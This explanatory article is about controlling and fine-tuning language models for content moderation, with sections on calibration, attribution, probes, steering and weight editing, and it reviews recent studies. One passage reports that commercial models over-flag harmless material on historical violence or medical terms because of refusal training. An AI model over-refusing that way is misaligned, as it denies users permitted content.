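# Fine-tuning language models for predictable behaviour, with content moderation as the example

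## What it means to control a moderation model

Content moderation means deciding which posts, comments, images and messages may stay on an online service. The service writes rules for what it allows, and people or software apply them to what users submit. Large language models do a growing share of this work. These are programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, and they can classify whether a post breaks a rule. Developers can adapt such a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples chosen for one purpose. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Moderation is a good case for studying how predictable fine-tuning can make a model, because the service writes down the behaviour it wants before the model classifies any posts.

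The deployer is the organisation that puts a model to use and sets its goals. The policy is the deployer's written rules, and a flag is a decision that a piece of content breaks the policy.

Suppose a deployer runs a neighbourhood forum whose policy includes the rule "Do not offer prescription medicines for sale." A member writes, "The pharmacy has run out of my inhaler again. Does anybody know who still sells them near the station?" The moderation model flags the post. The deployer disagrees, because the member wants to buy an inhaler, not sell one. An engineer correctly identifies the cause, which is that a medicine's name near the word "sells" raises the model's score, no matter who is selling. The next morning, another member asks which chemist sells the children's version, and the model flags that post too. The deployer now knows why the model makes this mistake, but the model still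 makes it because nobody has changed its weights or instructions.

The deployer can get a different decision by rewording the rule, moving the score at which a post counts as flagged, altering the model's internal activations while it runs (a technique called steering), or fine-tuning the weights. Any of these changes can also affect posts that nobody had complained about, including posts from people who really are selling inhalers.

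### Explanation and control

Peter Hase, in *Interpretable and Controllable Language Models*, a talk on his doctoral research at the University of North Carolina, calls a model interpretable if we can form accurate beliefs about the causal chains of events that lead to its outputs. An explanation of a flag is therefore an account of what caused it, and it is faithful if that account is true of the model. Hase distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is whether the explanation sounds like valid reasoning. He suggests testing an explanation by changing the input along the lines it suggests and checking whether the output changes as predicted. In the inhaler case, the engineer could replace "sells" with "has" and run the post again. If the flag stays, the explanation was wrong or at least incomplete.

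The difference matters because language models write fluent explanations on request. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026), a survey by Google researchers, cites work in which models' step-by-step reasoning rationalised wrong answers, and other work in which fluent text led human moderators to accept incorrect explanations as logical.

Hase calls a model controllable if we can specify certain outputs for certain inputs. The specification may be formal (a given output should have a given probability) or informal (the model should never produce content that harms its readers). He calls the ability to fix individual errors as they turn up fine-grained control, which is roughly what the forum's deployer wants. Since anyone can write a specification, control for a deployer also has to include getting the specified outputs.

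Hase (2024), in the thesis *Interpretable and Controllable Language Models*, argues that developers can often control a model without explaining its behaviour. They can train it on demonstrations of the behaviour they want, and where that works they don't need to know why the model erred before or how it reaches the right answer now. He says this is the main reason research on interpretability and on control developed separately, though he expects the two areas to draw closer as the understanding of models' internal mechanisms improves. Explanations also help with testing in a way that demonstrations do not. A deployer who could verify that a model reasons correctly would not have to test it on every kind of input, and even an unverified explanation points to inputs worth testing. From the engineer's finding, for example, the deployer knows to collect posts in which people ask where to buy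 things.

Engineers outside machine learning make a similar distinction. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification, defines control as monitoring a system's output, comparing it with the expected output, and taking corrective action when the two differ. It notes that controllability can matter most for systems whose techniques cannot provide full explainability. The specification relies on a person or external system that can step in and take over, which is of limited use in moderation. A human moderator who restores the inhaler post corrects one output, but the model will flag the next such post, and on a large service nobody is watching most of them. A deployer therefore needs control that extends to decisions no person will review.

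### Three kinds of moderation model

A deployer's control over a moderation model depends on where the policy enters the system. In the older arrangement, it enters through labels. Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-as-Prompt*, a paper from the audio company Spotify, describe how experts write guidelines, human annotators label content by them, and training adjusts a model's weights to fit the labels. This produces a classifier with fixed categories such as "hate speech" or "drug sales", often built on BERT, a small language model from 2018. The classifier never receives the policy itself. Because it learns from many labels, individual annotators' mistakes partly average out, but changing a rule is laborious. If the forum decided to ban requests for medicines as well as offers, somebody would have to relabel the old posts, which Palla and colleagues note is often impractical,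 and then train the model again.

A deployer can instead give a general-purpose language model the policy as text with every decision, so that editing a sentence changes the rule. This approach is called policy-as-prompt, and critics consider it too unstable to rely on by itself (for example, *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, 2026). General models also carry over behaviour from their earlier training. Kath and colleagues report that commercial models tend to flag harmless material on historical violence or medical terminology because they have learned to avoid harmful requests.

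Other models combine the two approaches. Developers fine-tune a language model for moderation, and the deployer still supplies the policy as text. The survey's main example is Llama Guard, a family of models from Meta. Meta fine-tuned Llama Guard on examples sorted by a taxonomy of unsafe content, but administrators can give it a different policy in the prompt, such as a ban on all mention of cryptocurrencies, without retraining it. Ideally, this fine-tuning teaches a model to apply whatever policy it receives. It may also teach the model the policy behind the training examples, and the two results look the same until someone supplies a policy that differs from that one.

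### Where language models now work in moderation

Platforms use language models for more than detection. Kath and colleagues divide moderation into four stages and find that language models are used in each.

In labelling, the models produce or annotate training examples for other models. The survey describes an experiment on biased news text in which several language models voted on each example and produced 48,330 labels. Classifiers trained on those labels did about as well as classifiers trained on experts' labels. The survey suggests that the method carries over to abuse, which is reasonable, though media bias is a different task. It also reports that a labelling model that over-flags or under-flags passes that tendency on to models trained on its output.

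Running a large model on every post to detect violations is often too slow and too expensive for a big platform, so small, fast models typically handle most posts and larger ones take the unclear cases, such as sarcasm or coded language. A deployer with this arrangement has to control every model in the chain, because the large model never sees a post that the small one has already let through.

In review and appeals, language models summarise evidence for human moderators and draft explanations for users. In auditing, they generate adversarial posts to find weak points and search past decisions for bias against particular groups.

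The survey draws mostly on published research, and platforms' own practice is harder to see. According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, summarising Financial Times reporting, Meta moved roughly half of its human moderation requests to language models in 2025 and planned to pass 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026. The models learn from human reviewers' past decisions, so the reviewers' habits enter the system along with the written policy. Meta (2026) announced in March that people would keep a key role in the highest-risk decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement.

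Accounts differ on whether the change has gone well. Meta says that in its latest tests the new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans and find 10% more violations. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, relays Guardian interviews in which Meta employees describe wrongful removals and a poor grasp of nuance, particularly outside English. Both accounts could be accurate, because an average over all enforcement can improve while decisions in some languages get worse.

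### How fine-tuning changes a model

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on inputs paired with the outputs it should give. Ji, Goldstein and Lohn (2023), in *Controlling Large Language Model Outputs*, a primer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, call it one of the most common ways to modify a language model, and one that depends on having specialised, high-quality data. For moderation the input x would be the policy and a post, and the desired output y would be the correct decision, perhaps with a short reason. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training loss is the negative log-probability of the desired output, added up over its tokens:

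L = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + …]

If the desired output is the single token "allowed" and the model gives it a probability of 0.05, the loss is about 3.0 (using natural logarithms). At a probability of 0.95, the loss is about 0.05. For each batch of examples, the training program calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

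The formula has no term for the reason behind a decision or for posts outside the training set. Suppose the forum's deployer fine-tunes the model on two hundred inhaler questions labelled "allowed", and the loss falls. The model may now separate buyers from sellers, or it may give a lower score to any post that mentions inhalers, which would let sellers through as well. The loss on those two hundred examples does not show which happened, but the deployer can find out by testing the model on posts from actual sellers, if some were set aside for this.

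Updating every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, so many developers train low-rank adapters instead. The original weight matrix W stays frozen, and training adjusts only two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it: W′ = W + BA. If W is 4,096 × 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B is 4,096 × 16 and A is 16 × 4,096, training adjusts 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many. The deployer can store a separate adapter for each purpose and remove it to restore the original model. An adapter's small size limits how W can change, but the change can still affect posts the deployer didn't have in mind, because the model uses the altered matrix to process every post.

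Reinforcement learning, the other main form of fine-tuning, has the model produce its own outputs, scores them, and adjusts the weights to make higher-scoring outputs more likely. The scores may come from a fixed rule or from a second model trained on human preferences. If they reward unwanted behaviour, the model learns it.

### Counting the errors

Most moderation models can give a score with their decision, often the probability they assign to the answer "violates". An output counts as a flag when its score is above a set threshold. Palla and colleagues list setting thresholds among the steps that make a policy enforceable, and the threshold is the easiest control for a deployer to adjust. Raising it usually makes the remaining flags more reliable but lets more violations through.

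Calibration is the match between a model's stated probabilities and how often it is right. Among posts that a well-calibrated model scores at 0.9, about 90% break the rule. This holds only for the mix of posts on which calibration was measured. If a model is well calibrated on a test set where half the posts are violations, and is then used on a forum where 1% are, a score of 0.9 will correspond to a violation only about 8% of the time, assuming the violating and non-violating posts each resemble those in the test set.

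Precision is the share of flags that are correct. Recall is the share of violations that the model flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and is low whenever either is low.

Precision is hard to keep high when few posts break the rule. If 1% of 1,000,000 posts break it, a model with 90% recall that wrongly flags 1% of the permitted posts will flag 9,000 posts correctly and 9,900 wrongly, so its precision is about 48%.

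| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the rule | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Permitted | 9,900 | 980,100 | 990,000 |
| Total | 18,900 | 981,100 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 9,000 ÷ 18,900, or about 48%. The model handles 99% of permitted posts correctly, but permitted posts are so much more common than violations that more than half of its flags are wrong. F1 is about 0.62. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is 98.9%, slightly below the 99% that a model would score by never flagging anything. If violations were ten times rarer, and the model had the same recall and still wrongly flagged 1% of permitted posts, precision would drop to about 8%. To reach 90% precision in the original example, the deployer would have to cut wrong flags from 9,900 to 1,000, or about one permitted post in a thousand.

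Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts enforcement precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, far above 48%. These figures are for a whole system of models and reviewers, so they do not show how any single model performs. Precision also does not measure how many violations stayed up. To cover missed violations, Meta publishes prevalence, an estimate of the share of views that are of violating content. In the second quarter of 2026, prevalence on Facebook was 0.07–0.08% for adult nudity and sexual activity and 0.20–0.21% for violent and graphic content. Neither figure can be used in place of the 1% in the example, because both are shares of views rather than posts and include only what remains after enforcement. They do suggest that a deployer working on one rule at a time should expect violations to be rare.

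The choice of denominator also changes how large an error rate seems. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) states that about one in ten removals was a mistake, and that these mistaken removals made up less than 0.1% of all content. Meta counts its content in hundreds of billions of pieces a quarter, so even the second figure could mean a hundred million or more wrongful removals.

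### Five requirements

No settled standard defines how much control over a moderation model is enough. In October, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, announced in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) that it was researching guidance for the industry. The five requirements below are a working grouping, not drawn from any standard or law: decisions that match the policy, steerability, consistency, limited side effects, and a measured error rate.

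Matching the policy is the obvious requirement and the least well defined, because someone has to decide which decisions are correct. Palla and colleagues point out that a deployer can only indirectly check whether a prompt conveys the policy's intent, by comparing the model's decisions with human labels or expert judgements. But in one dataset that Kath and colleagues describe, annotators reached only moderate agreement on statements whose toxicity was implicit. A deployer therefore needs a set of posts with decisions it is prepared to defend, including borderline posts like the inhaler question.

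A model can pass that test without relying much on the policy text, if the policy resembles what the model learned in training. Steerability is the extent to which changing the text changes the decisions it should and no others. If the forum extends its rule to cover requests for medicines, the inhaler question should become a violation, while a post recommending a dentist should stay up.

Consistency means that the same content gets the same decision across repeated runs, rewordings of the policy that keep its meaning, and retrained versions of the model. Kath and colleagues cite a study in which one model rated the same implicitly abusive sentence as harmful under one prompt template and neutral under another. They also cite a finding that scores from Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, shifted enough over time to change the ranking of models evaluated with it. A deployer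 has to test steerability as well as consistency, because a model that ignored the policy text would be perfectly stable under rewording but would have no steerability.

A correction should also not change the model's other decisions. Ji and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the available techniques were more like sledgehammers than scalpels. The decisions most at risk are probably those on posts similar to the ones being corrected. In experiments on editing single facts in a language model, Hase found it harder to preserve the model's performance on related data than on random data. For the forum, that means checking decisions on the sellers' posts first, then decisions under the harassment and spam rules, which the correction was not meant to affect.

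Finally, the deployer needs to keep measuring its error rate on live content. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes one method, in which the company samples the content it acted on, has people label each item as violating or not, and reports the share of correct actions with a 95% confidence range. Two people may label an item, with a third to break ties. A sample of flagged content gives only precision. To estimate recall, the deployer must also sample posts that the model left up, which takes a great many labels where violations are rare. Changes in labelling can also distort the results. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes an apparent rise in nudity on Instagram, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11%, to changes in how the company trained its reviewers and organised their work, which altered the labels. The same report mentions a bug in the software around the decisions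 that briefly more than doubled the number of false positives. A test of the model alone could easily have missed it.

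## Knowing why a model errs without being able to correct it

The engineer at the neighbourhood forum found out why the model had flagged a request for an inhaler. With a real classifier, people often look for such a cause by checking which words raised the score. Two widely used methods do this by giving every word a number, called its attribution.

Shapley Additive Explanations, or SHAP, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. It records the classifier's score with different words hidden, then averages how much each word adds to the score over the orders in which the words could be revealed. Suppose a classifier gives the inhaler post a score of 0.05 with "inhaler" and "sells" both hidden, 0.20 with only "inhaler" visible, 0.15 with only "sells" visible, and 0.80 with both visible. "Inhaler" adds 0.15 if it is revealed first and 0.65 if it is revealed second, so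 its attribution is the average, 0.40. "Sells" adds 0.10 or 0.60, so its attribution is 0.35. The two attributions add up to 0.75, the full rise in the score from 0.05 to 0.80.

Integrated Gradients uses the vectors that represent the words inside the model. It moves from a blank input to the real one in small steps and measures at each step how sensitive the score is to each word's vector. A word's attribution is the average sensitivity multiplied by the distance its vector moved.

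In *Beyond Accuracy*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) applied both methods to a harmful-content classifier. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on 20,000 comments from news websites and tested it on 4,000 others. Accuracy was 94%, though a classifier that never flagged anything would have scored 92%. The model caught 196 of the 316 toxic comments and wrongly flagged 118 harmless ones, so precision and recall were both about 62%.

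The wrongly flagged comments were often political or emotional, with a single word carrying most of the attribution. One was a sarcastic remark about Hillary Clinton and the "deplorable masses". The missed comments tended to be indirect or rhetorical, with weak attributions spread over many words. A deployer can collect comments of both kinds and test the model on them.

Dhara and Sheth present explanations as a resource for transparency and diagnosis, not for improving performance. As at the forum, the analysis does not change the classifier's weights, so it would still make the same 238 errors. They did not test whether someone could use the attributions to reduce that number, for example by choosing better training comments.

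### Four gaps between explanation and control

An explanation may misdescribe the model. When applied to the same classifier, SHAP attributed the output mainly to a few explicit words, while Integrated Gradients spread the attribution over the context. Dhara and Sheth judged these explanations by reading them and did not measure faithfulness, so their study cannot show which is more accurate. The reasons that moderation models write for their own flags can also be untrue.

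Even exact attributions don't show how words interact. The two words in the inhaler post would also get the values 0.40 and 0.35 if each contributed the same amount with or without the other. Hiding "sells" would then lower the score to 0.45, whereas in the example it lowers the score to 0.20. With a threshold of 0.4, the post would stay flagged in the first case but not in the second, although the attributions are identical.

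An explanation may also hold for only one post. For example, the word "sells" may raise the score next to a medicine's name but make no difference in a post about a bakery. To draw a general conclusion about the model, someone has to test the word in many other posts, including some that nobody has complained about.

An engineer can have a true, general explanation of a model's errors and still have no way to fix their cause. The forum's deployer needs a way to make the model distinguish buyers from sellers, and knowing that it fails to do so does not provide one.

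Finally, what a decision should have been depends on the policy, not on what caused the decision. The model ignores who is selling, which is a defect only because the forum permits requests for medicines. On a forum that bans requests as well as offers, the same mechanism would be close to correct. The remark about Clinton counts as a false positive because its toxicity score in the dataset was below the cut-off of 0.5, but a deployer with a strict rule against contempt might want it flagged.

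### A test in medical triage

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether engineers can use information about a model's internal state to correct its errors. They studied medical triage, in which a model has to pick out the patient messages that need action. Moderation has the same structure, since the model either flags a case or misses it.

The researchers used 400 short cases, of which 144 contained a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction or an obstetric emergency. A physician wrote 200, and the other 200 were anonymised messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Three physicians labelled the cases and settled disagreements by consensus. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, a general-purpose model from Alibaba, flagged 65 of the 144 hazards, or 45%. Steerling-8B, a model from Guide Labs, flagged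 51, or 35%.

Before trying to correct Qwen, the researchers checked whether its activations distinguished the hazards at all. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for every token. Qwen has 28 layers, with 3,584 numbers per token. A linear probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as its input:

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, averaged over the tokens of the case. Training on labelled cases sets the weights w and the offset b, and the function σ converts the result to a probability. Training a probe does not change the language model.

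The best probe, at layer 23, reached an AUROC of 98.2%. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen hazard scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case, so 50% is no better than guessing. Basu and colleagues subtract the model's detection rate of 45% from this figure and report a gap of 53 percentage points, but AUROC and detection rate measure different things. Accuracy is a fairer comparison. The probe classified 96% of the cases correctly, while 70% of the model's written answers were correct.

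They then tried four methods of correcting the models while they ran, without retraining them.

**Concept steering.** Steerling-8B is a concept bottleneck model, so its computation passes through a layer of concepts that people can interpret. It has 33,732 medical concepts, each with a weight between 0 and 1 that a user can overwrite. In principle, a user who finds that a concept is too weak can correct the model by raising its weight. For each case, the researchers chose the 20 concepts whose weights differed most between caught and missed hazards, and set them to several values. They reported the best results with the weights set to zero, which switches the concepts off. This corrected 17 of 85 misses among the physician-written cases but turned 25 of 47 correct detections into misses. Switching off random concepts instead corrected more misses but also lost more correct detections.

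**Autoencoder steering.** A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites activations as a combination of many features, only some of them active at a time. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes it as a set of linear probes without known labels. An encoder computes the strength of each feature, and a decoder rebuilds the activations from those strengths. To steer the model, an engineer sets a feature to a chosen strength and passes the rebuilt activations to the next layer. The researchers trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on layer 14 of Qwen and found 3,695 features associated with hazards. Setting the top 20 to their average strength in correctly flagged hazards, or to twice that strength, changed none of the model's decisions.

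**Activation patching** usually means copying activations from one run of a model into another to find which ones carry a piece of information. Basu and colleagues used a looser version, in which they averaged the activations for the hazards Qwen had caught, subtracted the average for those it had missed, and added the resulting direction at layer 22 while the model answered.

**Steering vectors.** A steering vector v is a direction that an engineer adds to the activations h to push the output one way. The new activations are h′ = h + αv, where α sets the strength. Here v was again the average for caught hazards minus the average for missed ones, this time at layer 23. The last two methods are therefore nearly the same intervention, so the study's four arms tested fewer than four independent ideas.

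| Intervention | Model | Misses corrected | Correct detections broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts switched off | Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 (20%) | 25 of 47 (53%) |
| Random concepts switched off | Steerling-8B | 26 of 85 (31%) | 29 of 47 (62%) |
| Autoencoder features fixed | Qwen | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Activation patching, α = 5 | Qwen | 16 of 79 (20%) | 5 of 65 (8%) |
| Steering vector, α = 1 | Qwen | 5 of 79 (6%) | 5 of 65 (8%) |
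| Random direction, α = 1 | Qwen | 7 of 79 (9%) | 7 of 65 (11%) |
| Steering vector, α = 10 | Qwen | 19 of 79 (24%) | 4 of 65 (6%) |

The strongest steering vector did best, raising the number of hazards caught from 65 to 80 of 144 (45% to 56%), but it left 60 of the original 79 misses uncorrected. At a strength of 1, steering did no better than a random direction. At a strength of 5 it clearly did better, with a net gain of 10 cases compared with a net loss of 6 for the random direction. The researchers ran out of computing time before running the random control at a strength of 10.

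The concept results look mostly like noise. With random concepts switched off, Steerling flagged 38% of the hazards it had caught before and 31% of those it had missed, so the earlier decision hardly predicted the later one. The baseline answers came from random sampling, so some of these reversals may be ordinary variation between runs. A moderation model that varied this much would fail the consistency requirement even without steering.

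### How far the triage result reaches

The scoring method probably counted some detected hazards among the 79 misses. The researchers counted a hazard as detected when the model's answer contained one of a list of phrases, such as "call your doctor". Qwen often addressed the care coordinator instead and recommended contacting the patient's doctor, which the list did not cover. A refined list raised its detection rate from 45% to 73%. Basu and colleagues point out that the original list applied equally to steered and unsteered answers, so it should not have favoured either. But the list still affects what a correction means, because if about half of the misses were differences in phrasing, the steering vector, which they built by contrasting caught with missed hazards, may partly represent a way of phrasing advice.

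The probe's score is also weak evidence that the model had worked out which patients were in danger, because much of the signal may lie in the vocabulary and style of the cases. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real messages. A classifier that could only tell these two kinds of writing apart would get 80% of the cases right and reach an AUROC of about 83%. A probe at the first layer, where the model has done little processing, already reached 96%.

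The study also built the steering vector from the same 144 hazards on which it tested it, which tends to make the result look better than it is. The comparison covers only hazards, so it doesn't show how many harmless cases steering turned into false alarms. A vector that made the model flag more cases of every kind would also correct misses. In moderation, where perhaps one post in a hundred is a violation, the number of false alarms would determine whether the correction was usable.

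The autoencoder result is weak evidence about autoencoders in general. The researchers trained theirs on only 62,662 tokens from these 400 cases, about four tokens per feature, because no ready-made one existed for this model. They suggest that later layers compensated for the change. The intervention may also have been too weak, since fixing random features had no effect either. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) offers another explanation, that a few extremely large activations distort what an autoencoder learns. In a grammar task on Qwen-2.5-7B, correcting for this problem raised the success rate of replacing selected features from 0% to 4.2%. On Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, the rate was 64–65% with or without the correction. *Steering LLMs?* reports that autoencoders can outperform simple steering baselines.

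In other experiments too, researchers could detect errors but not correct them. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied medical exam questions that a model usually answers correctly but sometimes gets wrong after long reasoning. A probe identified these failures with 71.6% accuracy, modestly better than the 66.7% from always guessing the more common class. Liu then tried 29 steering configurations on 1,273 questions, and the model's accuracy barely changed. The same code did steer a model's refusals, so a programming error is unlikely to explain the result. According to Liu's analysis, about 88% of the direction that marked these failures overlapped with a general difference between right and wrong answers. Steering along the shared part lowered accuracy by 12.1 percentage points.

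*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre et al., 2026) compares a behaviour that could be steered with one that mostly could not. Gemma 2-2B tends to wrap computer-readable output in formatting marks, and a single direction in its activations detected this habit and removed it in every test. The model also answers questions about countries that don't exist. From layer 5 onwards, a probe perfectly separated invented names from real ones, but adding the direction that separated their activations made the model invent more answers. A probe needs only a direction along which two groups of inputs differ. If the layers that produce the answer do not depend on that direction, moving the activations along it changes the probe's score but has little effect on the answer.

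The direction that did produce refusals lay at about 83° to one of the detecting directions. Turning the detecting direction 15° towards it made the model refuse 73% of questions with obviously invented names and 60% of those with plausible ones, while wrongly refusing 1.8% of real questions. So a direction that detects an error can sometimes be adjusted to partly correct it. The angle did not predict which behaviours could be steered, so an engineer would still have to try each one.

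None of this shows that fine-tuning would have corrected the triage errors. Basu and colleagues suggest that changing the weights may succeed where steering failed, but they did not fine-tune either model. Both models were small, at around 8 billion parameters. The study supports only the conclusion that, in these models, none of the methods tried produced accurate corrections, even though the probe was accurate.

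### Using the probe as the classifier

A triage assistant has to write advice, but a moderation model may only need to output a decision. If a probe separates violations from permitted posts better than the model's own answer does, the deployer can avoid the problem by using the probe's score as the decision. Basu and colleagues suggest something similar for triage, with a probe that sends doubtful cases to a person. Liu found that a probe could help decide when to withhold an answer, though its AUROC on new questions was only 61%.

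This weakens the comparison with moderation, because failure to steer the written answer matters less when nobody needs one. However, the probe learns from labelled examples. In the triage study these were cases judged by physicians, and in moderation they would be posts that people had already labelled under the policy. Like the older fixed-category classifiers, the probe would need new labels and more training whenever the policy changed, so it would not be steerable.

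Probes also make the kind of error that caused the forum's problem. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four language models to detect harmful requests. The 450 training prompts used the same alarming words in harmful and harmless requests, such as killing a person and killing a computer process. On held-out prompts of this sort, the probes' AUROC was 88–93%, compared with 73% for a classifier that used only the text. On prompts from other sources, the probes' AUROC fell to 67–84% and the text classifier's to 64%. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29–42% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

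Thresholds did not carry over either. Tsatsos set one to catch 90% of the harmful requests in the first collection, and it caught only 19–34% of those in the second. However, when Tsatsos applied the probes unchanged to later versions of the same language models, their AUROC on the first collection changed by less than 3 percentage points. A deployer could therefore keep a probe through some model updates if it checked the threshold and the false flags on its own posts each time.

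### Editing a model away from the located cause

Research before the triage study had already cast doubt on the idea that engineers should locate a behaviour inside a model and then change it there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this idea in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using facts stored in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters.

The researchers used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to locate facts in the model. In one example, the model assigned a probability of 0.92 to "Seattle" as the completion of a sentence about where the Space Needle is. Adding random noise to the name "Space Needle" lowered this to 0.001. The researchers then copied activations from the undisturbed run into the noisy one, a few layers at a time, and recorded how far the probability recovered. Layers that restored the answer carry information about the fact.

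They separately edited 652 facts with ROME, a method that rewrites part of one layer's weights so that the model gives a chosen false answer, for instance that a university in Madrid is in Sweden. The success of an edit at a given layer was barely related to whether tracing had found the fact there. At layer 6, the default for ROME, the correlation between the two was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

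One reason may be that ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, such as erasing a fact, where success varied more, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2 percentage points of the variation. Their explanation is that many layers could store a fact, so an edit in one layer can override what the model has stored in another. They limit the finding to short factual sentences and the models they tested.

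Wang and Veitch (2025) found the same for a broader behaviour, truthfulness, in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*. They used Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Following earlier research, they used probes to pick the 16 heads whose activations best separated true from false answers. Adding steering vectors at those heads improved the model's answers more than adding them at random heads. So far, this looked like good evidence that truthfulness was located in those 16 heads.

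The next experiment replaced the steering vectors with low-rank adapters, restricted to the chosen heads and trained to make true answers more likely than false ones. The adapters worked far better than the steering vectors and about as well as adapters trained across the whole model. They also worked about as well at 16 random heads as at the 16 that the probes had picked. A further test tried 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. For five of these heads, editing just that one was enough to match the full result, and none of the five had scored highly on the probe.

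This is partly good news for deployers, because training can find an effective change without anyone first identifying where to make it. That supports the earlier point in Hase's thesis that developers can often control a model without explaining it. But it also means that a successful edit is poor evidence for the explanation behind it. Even if the forum's engineer fixed the inhaler error by adjusting the components blamed for it, adjusting others might have worked just as well.

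Trained edits in general can control a model's behaviour without explaining it. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, took the directions that fine-tuning had learned for 11 tasks and used them as probes for the corresponding concepts. The directions changed the models' behaviour effectively but detected the concepts only slightly better than random directions did. Hsu and colleagues also built a method that learns how strongly to steer on each input, and with ten training examples per task it matched or exceeded the performance of low-rank adapters. The triage study used one fixed strength for all cases, so more flexible steering might have corrected more of the errors.

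### Judging explanations by the corrections they allow

In response to this problem, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that interpretability researchers should judge their work by whether it leads to decisions and interventions that people would not otherwise have made. They want researchers to specify the action precisely and test whether it works.

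They also want a comparison with simpler methods, because an intervention based on internal features has little practical use if a better prompt or a small adapter does the same job. They cite AxBench, a benchmark on which prompting and fine-tuning often outperformed such interventions. Another criterion, specificity, matches the requirement of limited side effects. The triage study counted broken detections as well as corrected misses but had no fine-tuning baseline, so it partly meets this standard.

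Orgad and colleagues argue that interpretability has been useful, and one of their examples is influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to a model's output. Researchers have used them to find mislabelled training examples and improve accuracy. In moderation this may be the most direct route from explanation to correction, because the explanation identifies which labels to fix before retraining the model. Orgad and colleagues also discuss the objection that basic research should follow curiosity, since nobody can predict which methods will be useful. They agree that exploratory work has value and ask only that the field keep track of what its findings make possible.

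Barez's January 2026 research agenda, *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, proposes a system built around this standard. A doctor who doubts a model's recommendation asks what influenced it and receives an answer in medical terms. If the answer reveals a mistake, such as too much weight on the patient's age, the doctor asks in ordinary language for a correction. A software agent then finds the model components involved, chooses an editing method, changes the weights and tests for side effects. Barez would measure the explanations by how many known errors they help experts catch, how quickly experts catch them, and how often the explanations lead experts to reject correct predictions. A moderation team could run the same test with posts for which it had already agreed on the correct decision.

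The system does not exist yet. Barez proposes to treat a successful intervention as proof that the system located the cause correctly, but Wang and Veitch's trained edits succeeded at random locations, so success alone cannot prove that. The evidence would have to come from the agenda's other checks, such as inputs designed to separate rival explanations. A deployer who had tested a correction on enough other posts could still use it, even if its explanation was wrong.

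Barez also acknowledges that a request for a correction can be ambiguous. A doctor might say that the model gives too much weight to age without saying how much would be right, and removing age altogether would damage legitimate medical reasoning. The agent is supposed to ask when this happens. A moderation deployer would likewise have to decide how much weight the word "sells" should get, and specify it with a rule or labelled examples.

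## Prompting, steering and fine-tuning compared on the same tasks

A deployer with a written rule and some labelled examples can put the rule in the prompt, build a steering vector from the examples, or fine-tune the model on them. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers mostly compare steering methods with one another or with prompting, and rarely with fine-tuning.

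### Access, cost and reversibility

| Intervention | What it changes | Access needed | To revise it | To undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The input | Sending text to the model | Edit the text | Delete the text |
| Steering | The activations | The model's internals while it runs | Build a new vector and choose its strength | Stop adding the vector |
| Low-rank adapter | The weights, through a separate add-on | The weights, or a provider that trains adapters for customers | Retrain on new examples | Remove the adapter |
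| Full fine-tuning | All the weights | The weights, or a provider's training service | Retrain on new examples | Reload a saved copy of the original |

A deployer that uses a commercial model over the internet usually can't access its activations, which rules out steering. Prompting needs no training, but the model has to process the policy along with every post, so a long policy adds computation to each decision. Steering and fine-tuning require most of their computation before deployment. For steering, much of it goes into finding a suitable strength. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that this search can take hundreds of generated responses for a single vector, and that the best strength varies between vectors. Its method avoids the search by training the strength together with the direction.

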